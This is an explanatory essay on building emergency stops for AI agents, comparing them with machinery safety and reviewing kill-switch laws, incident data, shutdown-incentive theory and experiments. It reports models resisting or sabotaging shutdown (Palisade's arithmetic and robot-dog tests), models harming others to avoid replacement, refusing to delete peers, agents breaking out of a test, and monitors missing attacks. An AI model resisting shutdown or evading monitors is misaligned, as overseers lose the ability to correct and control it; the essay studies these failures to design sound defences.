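The stop categories for machines have rough equivalents in software. In a category 0 stop, the company ends the program and cancels every key at once. In a category 1 stop, it cuts off the model, allows perhaps a minute to settle unfinished work, and then cancels the keys whether or not it is settled. A pause that leaves the program in memory with working keys resembles category 2. Such a pause is convenient for asking the agent a question but unsuitable for an emergency.

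A cancelled key can keep working until it expires, because many services check only its digital signature and expiry date, without confirming with the issuer that it is still valid. If someone cancels a one-hour key soon after it is issued, it may still work for most of the hour. To shorten this delay, the designer can issue keys that last five minutes, or route every request through a gateway that checks permission each time.

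In a category 1 stop, something other than the model should settle the unfinished work, because the model may be the cause of the trouble. Aviation engineers have a design for this, called runtime assurance. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify flies the aircraft, while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave the conditions from which a simple backup controller could recover. If it is, a switch hands control to the backup. Engineers verify the monitor, switch and backup thoroughly, so they do not have to prove that the complex controller is safe. The standards body ASTM International first published a practice for this in 2017. On F-16 fighters, a system that follows the same pattern rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up if the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

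The backup for the purchasing agent could be a short program without a language model. It would empty the outbox, look up each unconfirmed payment and delete the midnight job. Its own keys would permit nothing else, so a fault in it could do little damage.

The monitor is harder to copy. An aircraft's height and speed show fairly well whether it can still pull up, but no such measurement shows whether an email is misleading. A simple monitor can check amounts, recipients and the number of messages per minute, so runtime assurance protects the company's bank account better than its reputation. (Bengio and colleagues use the same term for something else, namely checking that an agent still behaves as it did when the company approved it.)

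### What one stop should cover

The span of control has to include everything the agent can set in motion, such as helper agents it has started or a script it has left on another server. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent, and none of them stops everything:

| Where to act | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued |
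| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The program's server | That company or its cloud provider | A copy started elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The program, with requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Existing chips, because export controls cover buying them, not running them |
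| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems, possibly with the logs lost |

The purchasing company can reach only the connections and perhaps the program's server. That is enough for most purposes if every connection runs through one gateway and only the gateway holds the keys, because closing the gateway then cuts off all the agent's tools at once.

Software also makes it easy to offer stops with several spans, because a gateway can label each request with the agent and task it came from. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

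### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Without a way to stop only part of a system's use, operators may have to stop more than they need to. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A version with some safeguards lifted, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

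According to Perez, who relies largely on Anthropic's own statements, the government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. It then trained a classifier that filters requests to block the bypass, and access returned in stages until 1 July.

American users of Fable 5, who were not covered by the order, therefore lost access for more than two weeks. Recording every user's nationality in advance would have allowed a narrower stop but reduced privacy somewhat. IP addresses would not have been enough, because they show location rather than nationality. A control based on what the model does would have matched the hazard better. The eventual remedy worked this way, blocking the bypass for everyone and leaving the rest of the service running. If Anthropic had been able to block all cybersecurity requests within minutes, it could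 have offered the government that alternative, though it would not have complied with an order about who could use the model.

For businesses that depend on a model, such a withdrawal is like a power cut. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that it could disrupt their work overnight. The purchasing agent therefore needs to enter the same safe state whether its model becomes unavailable or an employee stops it.

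### Who or what triggers the stop

Anyone who can reach an emergency stop button on a factory floor may press it. If anyone on the internet could send an AI system a stop command, saboteurs could use it, so the software has to check who sent the command. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

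Requiring a senior manager's login would make the agent too hard to stop, especially at night. The company could let every employee pause the agent and reserve permanent measures, such as deleting it, for a few named people. The command should go to the gateway rather than to the agent as a chat message, which the model might misread.

Like an interlock, a spending limit works without anyone watching. To catch subtler problems, OpenAI uses an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff. Axios reports that the staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a better default than the one in Uber's test car, which delayed braking while it checked for a false alarm. Still, 30 minutes is a long time to wait, given that Knight lost its $460 million in 45. If the designers have made sure that a pause does little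 harm, staff can pause first and investigate afterwards.

Monitors also miss attacks. In an Anthropic test that Axios describes, a monitor had ten chances to detect each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 in all ten attempts and missed 20 every time. AI systems therefore still need limits that don't depend on recognising bad behaviour.

### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

Bengio and colleagues make interruptibility one of ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls. The researchers want developers to place these controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the underlying system.

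Even an agent with no tendency to resist a stop could disable one by accident. The purchasing agent runs code, and if its account can edit the gateway's settings or issue new keys, it could disable its own stop while trying to fix a connection error. Its account should have neither permission, and the logs should go somewhere it can't change them. The gateway should run on its own server to avoid common-cause faults. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots.

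### When contact is lost

If the monitoring service fails, the agent could carry on unwatched. The designer can prevent this with the principle behind the air brake and the watchdog timer. The gateway grants permission for one minute at a time, and the monitoring service has to keep renewing it. The gateway, not the agent, must enforce the expiry.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar scheme for hardware in 2024, in which AI chips run only while they have a valid licence. Perez points out that the value of such a scheme depends on who decides whether to renew a licence, and on what evidence.

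The drawback, as Cruise's taxis showed, is that a single failure stops the whole fleet. That is tolerable if it only makes invoices late, but an agent that sorts emergency calls would need a fallback, such as passing every call to a person.

### Restarting and testing

Cloud platforms commonly restart programs that crash. If someone only ends an AI agent's program, the platform may restart it within seconds, which breaks the rule that only a deliberate reset may permit a restart. The stop therefore has to be a stored setting that blocks the agent until an authorised person clears it.

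Before clearing the stop, staff should save the logs, find the cause, issue new keys and review the queued tasks, since three hours of orders would otherwise go out at once. They can then restart the agent with a lower spending limit. Perez found no law or framework that specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need.

To test the stop regularly, the company can run a copy of the agent with invented suppliers and a small bank account. Staff press stop while the copy has a helper agent running, a payment pending and a job scheduled. They measure the time until the last outside effect, not until the screen shows "stopped", and then check that the cancelled keys no longer work. They should repeat the test whenever someone adds a tool, because the new connection may bypass the gateway.

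### What laws and guidance require

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the language of machine safety. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The Act counts uses such as recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk, so this requirement probably wouldn't cover the purchasing agent. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

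Perez criticises the Act for leaving "safe state" undefined. A company using a high-risk system must suspend it if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use. He left out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, so his count understates the rules for driverless cars.

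The Singapore principle is non-binding guidance from more than 100 contributors, but it is more specific. It calls for graduated steps, from slowing an agent down, to isolating it, to ending it, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects. Bengio and colleagues leave for future work how to retire agents safely, including how to cancel their credentials and end their background tasks.

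In the United States, Congress has several bills before it. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) gives the details:

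- The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
- Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.
- Incidents during structured testing don't count.

The last point is a notable gap because, two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in an attack that began inside a test. Perez adds that the bill sets neither a time limit for a shutdown nor conditions for ending it. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that in October Lieu hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress met in January. The bill was still in committee in late November.

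Other proposals differ on who should hold the switch. Senator John Kennedy wants the companies, not the government, to control it (FOX 13 Seattle, *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch' as AI models display rogue*, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead create a federal department with the power to have dangerous systems disconnected or made inoperative (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). That bill is in committee. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) reported that no vote was scheduled on any of the Senate's AI bills. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September, and a House bill of the same name followed eight days later (ITPro).

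### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied how often AI systems were stopped in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents according to his written instructions. He excluded 187 in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from companies, agencies, courts and service providers.

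The 80% figure doesn't measure how often stop buttons fail, because the database collects harms and will rarely include a stop that prevented one. Perez's definition of a stop also excludes withdrawals after the harm was complete. For example, when a security robot bruised a child in a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case counts as "no stop".

The classification is uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on how the system was stopped, if it was, but in only 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements with fixed rules and his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, mostly harder ones, and changed five, which shows that two models can make the same mistake.

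His finding about what was missing is the most fragile. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but did not exist, and he attributes 80% of these gaps to a lack of legal authority rather than technology. But he instructed the models to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, and by his figures, both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall to 41%.

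The pattern is reversed for agents, and the rule about deepfakes hardly affects it. The technology was missing in 30 of the 35 incidents in which an agent could have had a stop but didn't. Most of these involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, which is too few to show how well a stop like the purchasing agent's would work.

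## Where AI agents differ from machines that are stopped

The purchasing agent's stop is modeled on the stops used for machinery, which has properties that make it easier to stop. A lathe gains nothing by staying on, and it draws its power from one place. Its parts break by accident, at rates engineers can estimate, and people nearby can often see that something is wrong. An AI agent may have none of these properties. Engineers have at least a partial answer to each difference, but some answers are much better than others.

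### What an agent gains by staying on

Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a job and nothing if someone stops it, and there is a 30% chance that someone will. If the agent doesn't interfere, it can expect 70 points on average. If it could reliably prevent the stop, it would earn 100 points, minus any it lost in doing so. Prevention is therefore worth up to 30 points. An attempt that works half the time reduces the chance of a stop to 15% and is worth up to 15 points.

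This matters for any agent that chooses actions that score well and has an action available that affects the stop, even if the agent isn't afraid or conscious. The same reasoning applies to almost any task, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell's example of fetching coffee, because an agent that is off can't finish it.

Punishing the agent for tampering removes the incentive only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. Suppose tampering gains the agent up to 30 points, and its designers deduct 200 points whenever they catch it, but catch it only one time in ten. The expected penalty is 20 points, so the agent can still gain up to 10 points overall. The designers would have to catch it at least 15% of the time to remove the incentive.

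Not every AI system has this incentive. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero presumably doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't prevent them if it did, so it is as easy to stop as a lathe. An agent that reads company documents will probably learn that it has a stop, but its designers can still keep the stop out of its reach. If preventing the stop is impossible or would lose the agent far more than 30 points, the incentive does no harm.

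This is the best reply to the objection, but the people who operate the stop must also be out of the agent's reach. Thornley notes that an agent could make them promises or threats. An AI purchasing agent that can email the employee at the stop button can at least argue with them, so the employee should be able to stop it without reading its messages first.

### Removing the incentive

Machine operators have a similar incentive when defeating a guard saves them time, and the usual advice is to remove that gain before making the guard harder to defeat. Several researchers have tried to remove the incentive for AI agents. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) studied agents that learn from rewards. If people carry a robot indoors whenever it rains, it may learn to avoid working outside, or to avoid being carried in. Their remedy, as described in Arnold and Scheutz's *The “big red button”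 is too late* (2018), was to change certain learning methods so that interruptions don't teach the agent to avoid them. In the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), the agent instead stays uncertain about what people want, so a press of the button gives it useful information. Thornley's three theorems show how hard it is to remove the incentive entirely. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the press will try to cause it. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient it is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

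In the off-switch game, an agent has an incentive to accept being stopped only if it has good reason to trust the person's judgement. Suppose a purchase has a 60% chance of gaining the company 100 and a 40% chance of losing it 100. Going ahead is worth 20 on average. Leaving the decision to an employee who is always right is worth 60, because the employee stops the bad purchases. But if the employee misjudges more than 40% of purchases, good and bad alike, the agent does better by ignoring them. If the agent is 95% sure that the purchase is good, it does better by ignoring even an employee who is right 80% of the time, because going ahead is worth 90 on average and leaving the decision to the employee is worth 75. The incentive to accept the stop is therefore weakest when the agent is confident, even if it is wrong. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that people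 may be tempted to keep a useful system running even when they judge that it should be stopped.

Thornley illustrates the second theorem with an agent that discovers facts. Suppose its run can be short, ending in an early shutdown, or long, and that it can discover between zero and five facts in either. It prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of outcomes and its rankings are consistent, it can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. For example, if it is neutral between three facts in a short run and four in a long one, it must prefer five facts in a long run to three in a short one. It therefore prefers one run to the other in at least 30 pairs, which gives it a reason to influence the button.

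Designers can be sure that an agent won't manipulate its button only if the agent violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley finds no condition that an agent could clearly violate while staying both useful and easy to stop. He is exploring agents that don't rank every pair of outcomes. Such an agent would prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one.

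The theorems apply to agents that have stable preferences and plan at least one step ahead. Today's language models are less consistent, and rewording a prompt can change what they do. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether they resist being stopped.

### The Palisade experiments

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. A model has to solve a short series of arithmetic problems in an isolated computer environment and submit the answers at the end. Partway through, it receives a message that requesting the next problem will shut down the computer. If the model allows the shutdown, it can't finish the task. The researchers count a trial as resistance if the model interferes with the shutdown mechanism.

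*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 such trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes resisted shutdown. The rates differed greatly between models and depended on the wording of the instructions. Even when explicitly instructed not to interfere, some models interfered in up to 97% of trials.

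Developers usually put standing instructions in the "system prompt", which the model receives before the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. This is a problem because the system prompt is the obvious place for a rule that should apply to every user.

Palisade also tested a language model that controlled a robot dog through its camera and movement commands. The model's task was to patrol a room that contained a red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN". Palisade Research's *Technical Report* states that the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

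The physical trials show that the behaviour can occur outside simulation. But ten trials are too few to tell whether the physical robot resisted less often than the simulated one, because its true rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

The dog's button also worked differently from those on factory machines. Pressing it sent a signal to software that was supposed to shut the robot down, and the model could reach that software. A hardwired stop button opens contacts, and the motors lose power whatever the software does. Such a stop would have worked in all 110 trials, barring a broken part, although a walking robot might have fallen over. The experiment is therefore evidence about the model's behaviour and about the weakness of a stop that relies on software the model can reach, but it did not test whether a good stop would hold.

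### Ambiguous instructions or self-preservation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, offered a simpler explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The model has two instructions that conflict, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and doesn't know which comes first. The team built a similar test and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 runs under each of several conditions:

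| Instructions and timing | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| No clarified instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

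The low figure in the first row exaggerates the resistance, because the team used a stricter test than Palisade. They counted any response other than immediate compliance against the model, even harmless ones such as trying to submit its answers early. The other rows are more informative. If the model had a strong drive to preserve itself, both the threat of being wiped and a shutdown after the task should have made some difference. The clarified instructions also worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

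In a third of the runs in which the model did not comply at once, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. That share rose to 89% when the instructions had mentioned a shutdown in advance. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that the game is about to end may take this as the next puzzle.

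Palisade had also tried clarifying the instructions, but some resistance remained. DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified wording in its own test and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's. Both results are therefore probably sound, and small differences in wording explain at least part of the gap between them. According to Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite*, the psychologist Peter J. Marshall called the remaining resistance an open question.

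A small independent replication supports both sides. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, tested o4-mini with Palisade's published code. With Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's own 1,000 runs. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs.

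Like DeepMind's team, Palisade's researchers attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to complete the task, and DeepMind's team does not rule out a mild preference for staying on. The main dispute is over how worrying that drive is. Critics of the DeepMind post replied that it is what the theory predicts, since an agent with a task has a reason to avoid being stopped whether or not it values its own survival. They expect this reasoning to become more influential as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers answered that if a model's goals come from its instructions, developers can add a rule that people may always stop it. That would be much harder with goals that a model acquired in training and kept from one task to the next.

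A commenter also pointed to an experiment by Anthropic in which most models took harmful action to avoid being replaced, even though the replacement did not threaten any goal they had been given. This makes it harder to attribute every case of resistance to conflicting instructions. Anthropic could not say how much of the behavior came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion that they were being tested.

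When designing a stop, how often agents resist matters more than why. If a model never resists in 1,000 runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of resistance is below about 0.3%. At that rate, if a company stopped 10,000 agents a day, 30 could still resist. DeepMind's team expects that resistance could reappear in a modified test. An instruction to the model is like a warning sign on a machine, which comes last in the order of protective measures. Writing the instruction clearly takes almost no effort and evidently helps a great deal, but the stop should still work if the model ignores it.

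The same caution applies when one AI system is supposed to stop another. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports a University of California, Berkeley study in which models defied orders to delete another model, behavior the researchers called "peer-preservation". Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say That* (2026) mentions a possible explanation other than loyalty: safety training teaches models to avoid causing harm, and they may treat deleting a working system as harm. Either way, a company that uses one model to supervise another should let the supervising model request a stop but have a conventional program carry it out. A person or a simple spending limit should also be able to trigger the stop without the supervising model.

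### When there is no single supply to cut

Someone who pulls a lathe's plug knows that the whole lathe has stopped. An agent's program can run on several rented servers at once, start helper agents elsewhere, or continue as a copy that nobody knows about. This became a practical concern with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a large group of agents got out of a test and into another company's systems.

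Finding the copies one by one is unreliable. If staff have an independent 99% chance of finding each copy, they will find all 100 only 37% of the time. One missed copy may be enough to restart the others.

However, a copy of the purchasing agent's program is useless without a language model. If the model runs only on its provider's servers, the provider can refuse requests from all the copies at once. The copies also need keys to reach the bank and the email service. If those keys expire every few minutes unless the company renews them, the company can stop renewing them, and even copies that nobody has found will lose access.

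That answer doesn't work for an "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run. No provider can cut off a copy running on someone else's computer. The remaining options are to ask the computer's owner or the hosting company to act, or to block the agent's access to particular services. A copy that uses stolen keys is also beyond the company's control until the keys' issuer cancels them. Designers therefore have to prevent an agent from obtaining its own copy of the model or keys to other systems, because they may not be able to undo this later.

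Factory machines also have more than one source of energy, and workers have to isolate each of them before maintenance. But the builder can list those sources in advance, and the machine does not add new ones by itself. An AI agent that can rent servers or open accounts can add to the list of what people must shut off to stop it. Removing those abilities, or requiring a person's approval each time the agent uses them, keeps the list accurate.

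Some of an AI agent's effects remain after every copy of the program is gone. Once an agent has published a confidential file, other people can keep it and pass it on. As with a stray rocket, the agent has to be stopped in time, in this case before the file leaves the company. For example, the company can hold outgoing files until a program or a person has checked them.

### Why a learned component has no PFH

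Engineers can estimate a contactor's PFH, its rate of dangerous failures per hour, from past records because contactors wear out at roughly the same rate wherever the machine is. A trained neural network fails on particular inputs rather than through wear, and a network with fixed settings will usually make the same mistake every time it gets exactly the same input. Its failure rate therefore depends on where people use it.

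Suppose a network is meant to stop a robot when it detects a person. It misses one standing person in ten million and one crouching person in a hundred. Ten people an hour approach the robot.

| Hall | Share of people who crouch | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| People walk past | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000002, within the range for level c |
| People kneel to clear jams | 1 in 100 | 0.001, ten times the upper limit for level a |

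The network is the same in both halls, but its failure rate is about 500 times higher in the second, so no single probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) could describe it. An engineer could calculate a PFH for one hall, but it would become wrong when the company moved a workbench.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, divides AI technology into three classes. In Class I, engineers can apply the existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards leave gaps, but engineers can identify other methods to fill them. In Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. The report also classifies how the AI is used, from making safety decisions to having no influence on them. This second scale is more useful to most designers because they can often move the AI to a less critical role, like the camera that is allowed to slow a robot while a certified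 scanner is responsible for stopping it.

The report gives guidance, not requirements, and has no formula for converting a network's test accuracy into a PFH. ISO and the IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Engineers will still need evidence for each new place of use, because nobody writing such a document can know how many people will crouch there.

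The May 2026 text of the European Union's Machinery Regulation puts safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning in the group with the strictest assessment procedures. One reason for placing a product in that group is uncertainty in existing methods of risk assessment. The manufacturer must consider hazards from the machine's expected changes over its lifetime. The machine must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and it must be possible to correct it at any time. It must also be able to record data on its software's safety decisions, and the regulation requires that data to be kept for one year.

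The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning after delivery, but it may not cover one whose settings are fixed at the factory. If it doesn't, the manufacturer of a fixed network may face a lighter assessment, even though the PFH problem is the same. Fixing the settings does have a safety benefit, because engineers can at least test the same network that people will use.

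### Faults that plan

A second stop adds much protection only if it fails independently of the first, which is unlikely if something is trying to get past both. Suppose an agent or an attacker gets past the first stop once in 1,000 attempts and, having learned how it works, gets past the second half the time. Both stops then fail once in 2,000 attempts, so the second only halves the risk. The rate can also rise over time, because an adversary, unlike a worn contact, can keep trying.

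Engineers faced an adversary of this kind in 2017, when attackers broke into the safety system that was meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia if conditions became dangerous. The attackers' software, known as Triton, was designed to let them reprogram the safety controllers remotely, so they could have disabled the shutdown before causing an accident. The United States later attributed the attack to a Russian government research institute.

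The controllers contained three processors that compared their results. This protects very well against a broken processor, but much less well against someone who can change the program on all three. In August 2017, after the attackers had made changes, a comparison between the processors failed and the controllers shut the plant down. Investigators then found the attackers' software. The fail-safe design prevented a worse outcome only because the attackers had made a mistake.

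The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block remote reprogramming, but the plant's switch was set to allow it. Part of the remedy was therefore the familiar practice of keeping the key in the safe position, with an alarm that sounds if it isn't. Plant engineers also keep the safety system on a separate network from the office and check its program against an approved copy. None of these measures requires an estimate of how often attacks will happen.

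From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require machine builders to consider such attacks. Control systems will have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, and machines will have to collect evidence of any intervention in their safety-critical software. An agent that is part of the machine may not count as a "third party". The rule that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command covers that case better, because it applies whatever the cause.

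The main weakness of the comparison with Triton is that the attackers were outsiders, while an agent may already have an account on the network, permission to run programs and a good reason to be there. Plants also have rules for trusted employees, such as requiring two people to approve a change to the safety system. If this rule were applied to an agent, neither approval could come from the agent or from another agent it controls.

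### Whether the button comes too late

Arnold and Scheutz grant, for the sake of argument, that designers can build a stop that an AI system won't resist. They object that someone still has to know when to press it. If people wait for visible misbehaviour, some of the harm has already happened. To press it earlier, they would need a way to detect what the system is about to do, and proposals for stop buttons rarely include one. For example, a self-driving car might learn to ignore pedestrians waiting at junctions because slowing down for them takes time. Nobody would have reason to stop the car until it drove too fast past someone.

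They propose an "ethical core", a layer of software beneath the one in which the AI system runs, where the system can neither detect nor change it. It would work like this:

1. At irregular intervals, the core makes a copy of the system in its current state.
2. The copy runs in a simulation of the system's surroundings, while the original carries on working.
3. The core presents the copy with a situation that has a clearly correct response.
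4. If the copy responds correctly, the core ends the test.
5. If it doesn't, a simple shutdown program takes over the original, brings it into an orderly state and switches it off.

Arnold and Scheutz describe a rescue robot that earns points for reporting injured people and learns to earn more by injuring healthy ones. A stop button would help only after the first attack. Their proposed ethical core could detect the robot attacking a simulated person before it hurt anyone real.

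Making the test convincing is difficult. Arnold and Scheutz recall that Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI system that recognised the simulation could likewise behave well only there. Gemini often suspected that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, which suggests that this is a real problem, although suspecting a test is easier than reliably distinguishing one from real work. Testing a purchasing agent would also require simulated suppliers, a simulated bank and a simulated internet, all consistent with one another.

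Tests can miss a fault even if the agent doesn't recognise that it is being tested. If the core tests an agent once a day and each test has a 20% chance of revealing a particular fault, it will take five days on average to find it. There is about a one in three chance that the fault will go undetected in the first five tests, while the original agent keeps working. Arnold and Scheutz accept that passing the tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour. They would prefer systems with explicit rules that people can verify in advance, but don't expect most developers to build them.

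Conitzer worries that if developers plan to shut a system down once its abilities become dangerous, it may by then be able to stop them from doing so. He discusses giving the system the primary goal of being shut down and useful work as its secondary goal. It would run inside a deliberately weak barrier, with a shutdown button just outside and a stronger barrier around both. A system able to break through the first barrier would press the button and switch itself off, while a less capable one would do the work because it couldn't reach the button.

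This gives the system an incentive to bring about the stop instead of resisting it, which creates other problems. Conitzer warns that the system might do damage to get itself shut down, or start other AI systems to keep it off. After a shutdown, its developers might strengthen the first barrier and restart it, which would defeat the purpose. People might also come to depend on a system that one day reaches the button and shuts itself down. The proposal also assumes that developers can give a system a precise goal, which current training methods do not ensure.

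These proposals don't remove the need for an external stop. The ethical core's own last step is one, in which a separate program switches the system off without its cooperation. Arnold and Scheutz say that a button should be one backup among several, which is also ISO's position on the emergency stop. The great advantage of an external stop is that people can use it even if nobody predicted the problem. The employee who noticed orders to an unknown supplier didn't need a simulation that included that supplier, or a theory of why the agent had chosen it, to stop the agent.

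The harm an AI agent does before someone presses stop depends largely on what the agent can do until then. If a purchasing agent has no spending limit, even an attentive employee may stop it too late. A limit gives the employee time to notice a suspicious supplier, ask a colleague about it and stop the agent before the loss becomes serious.
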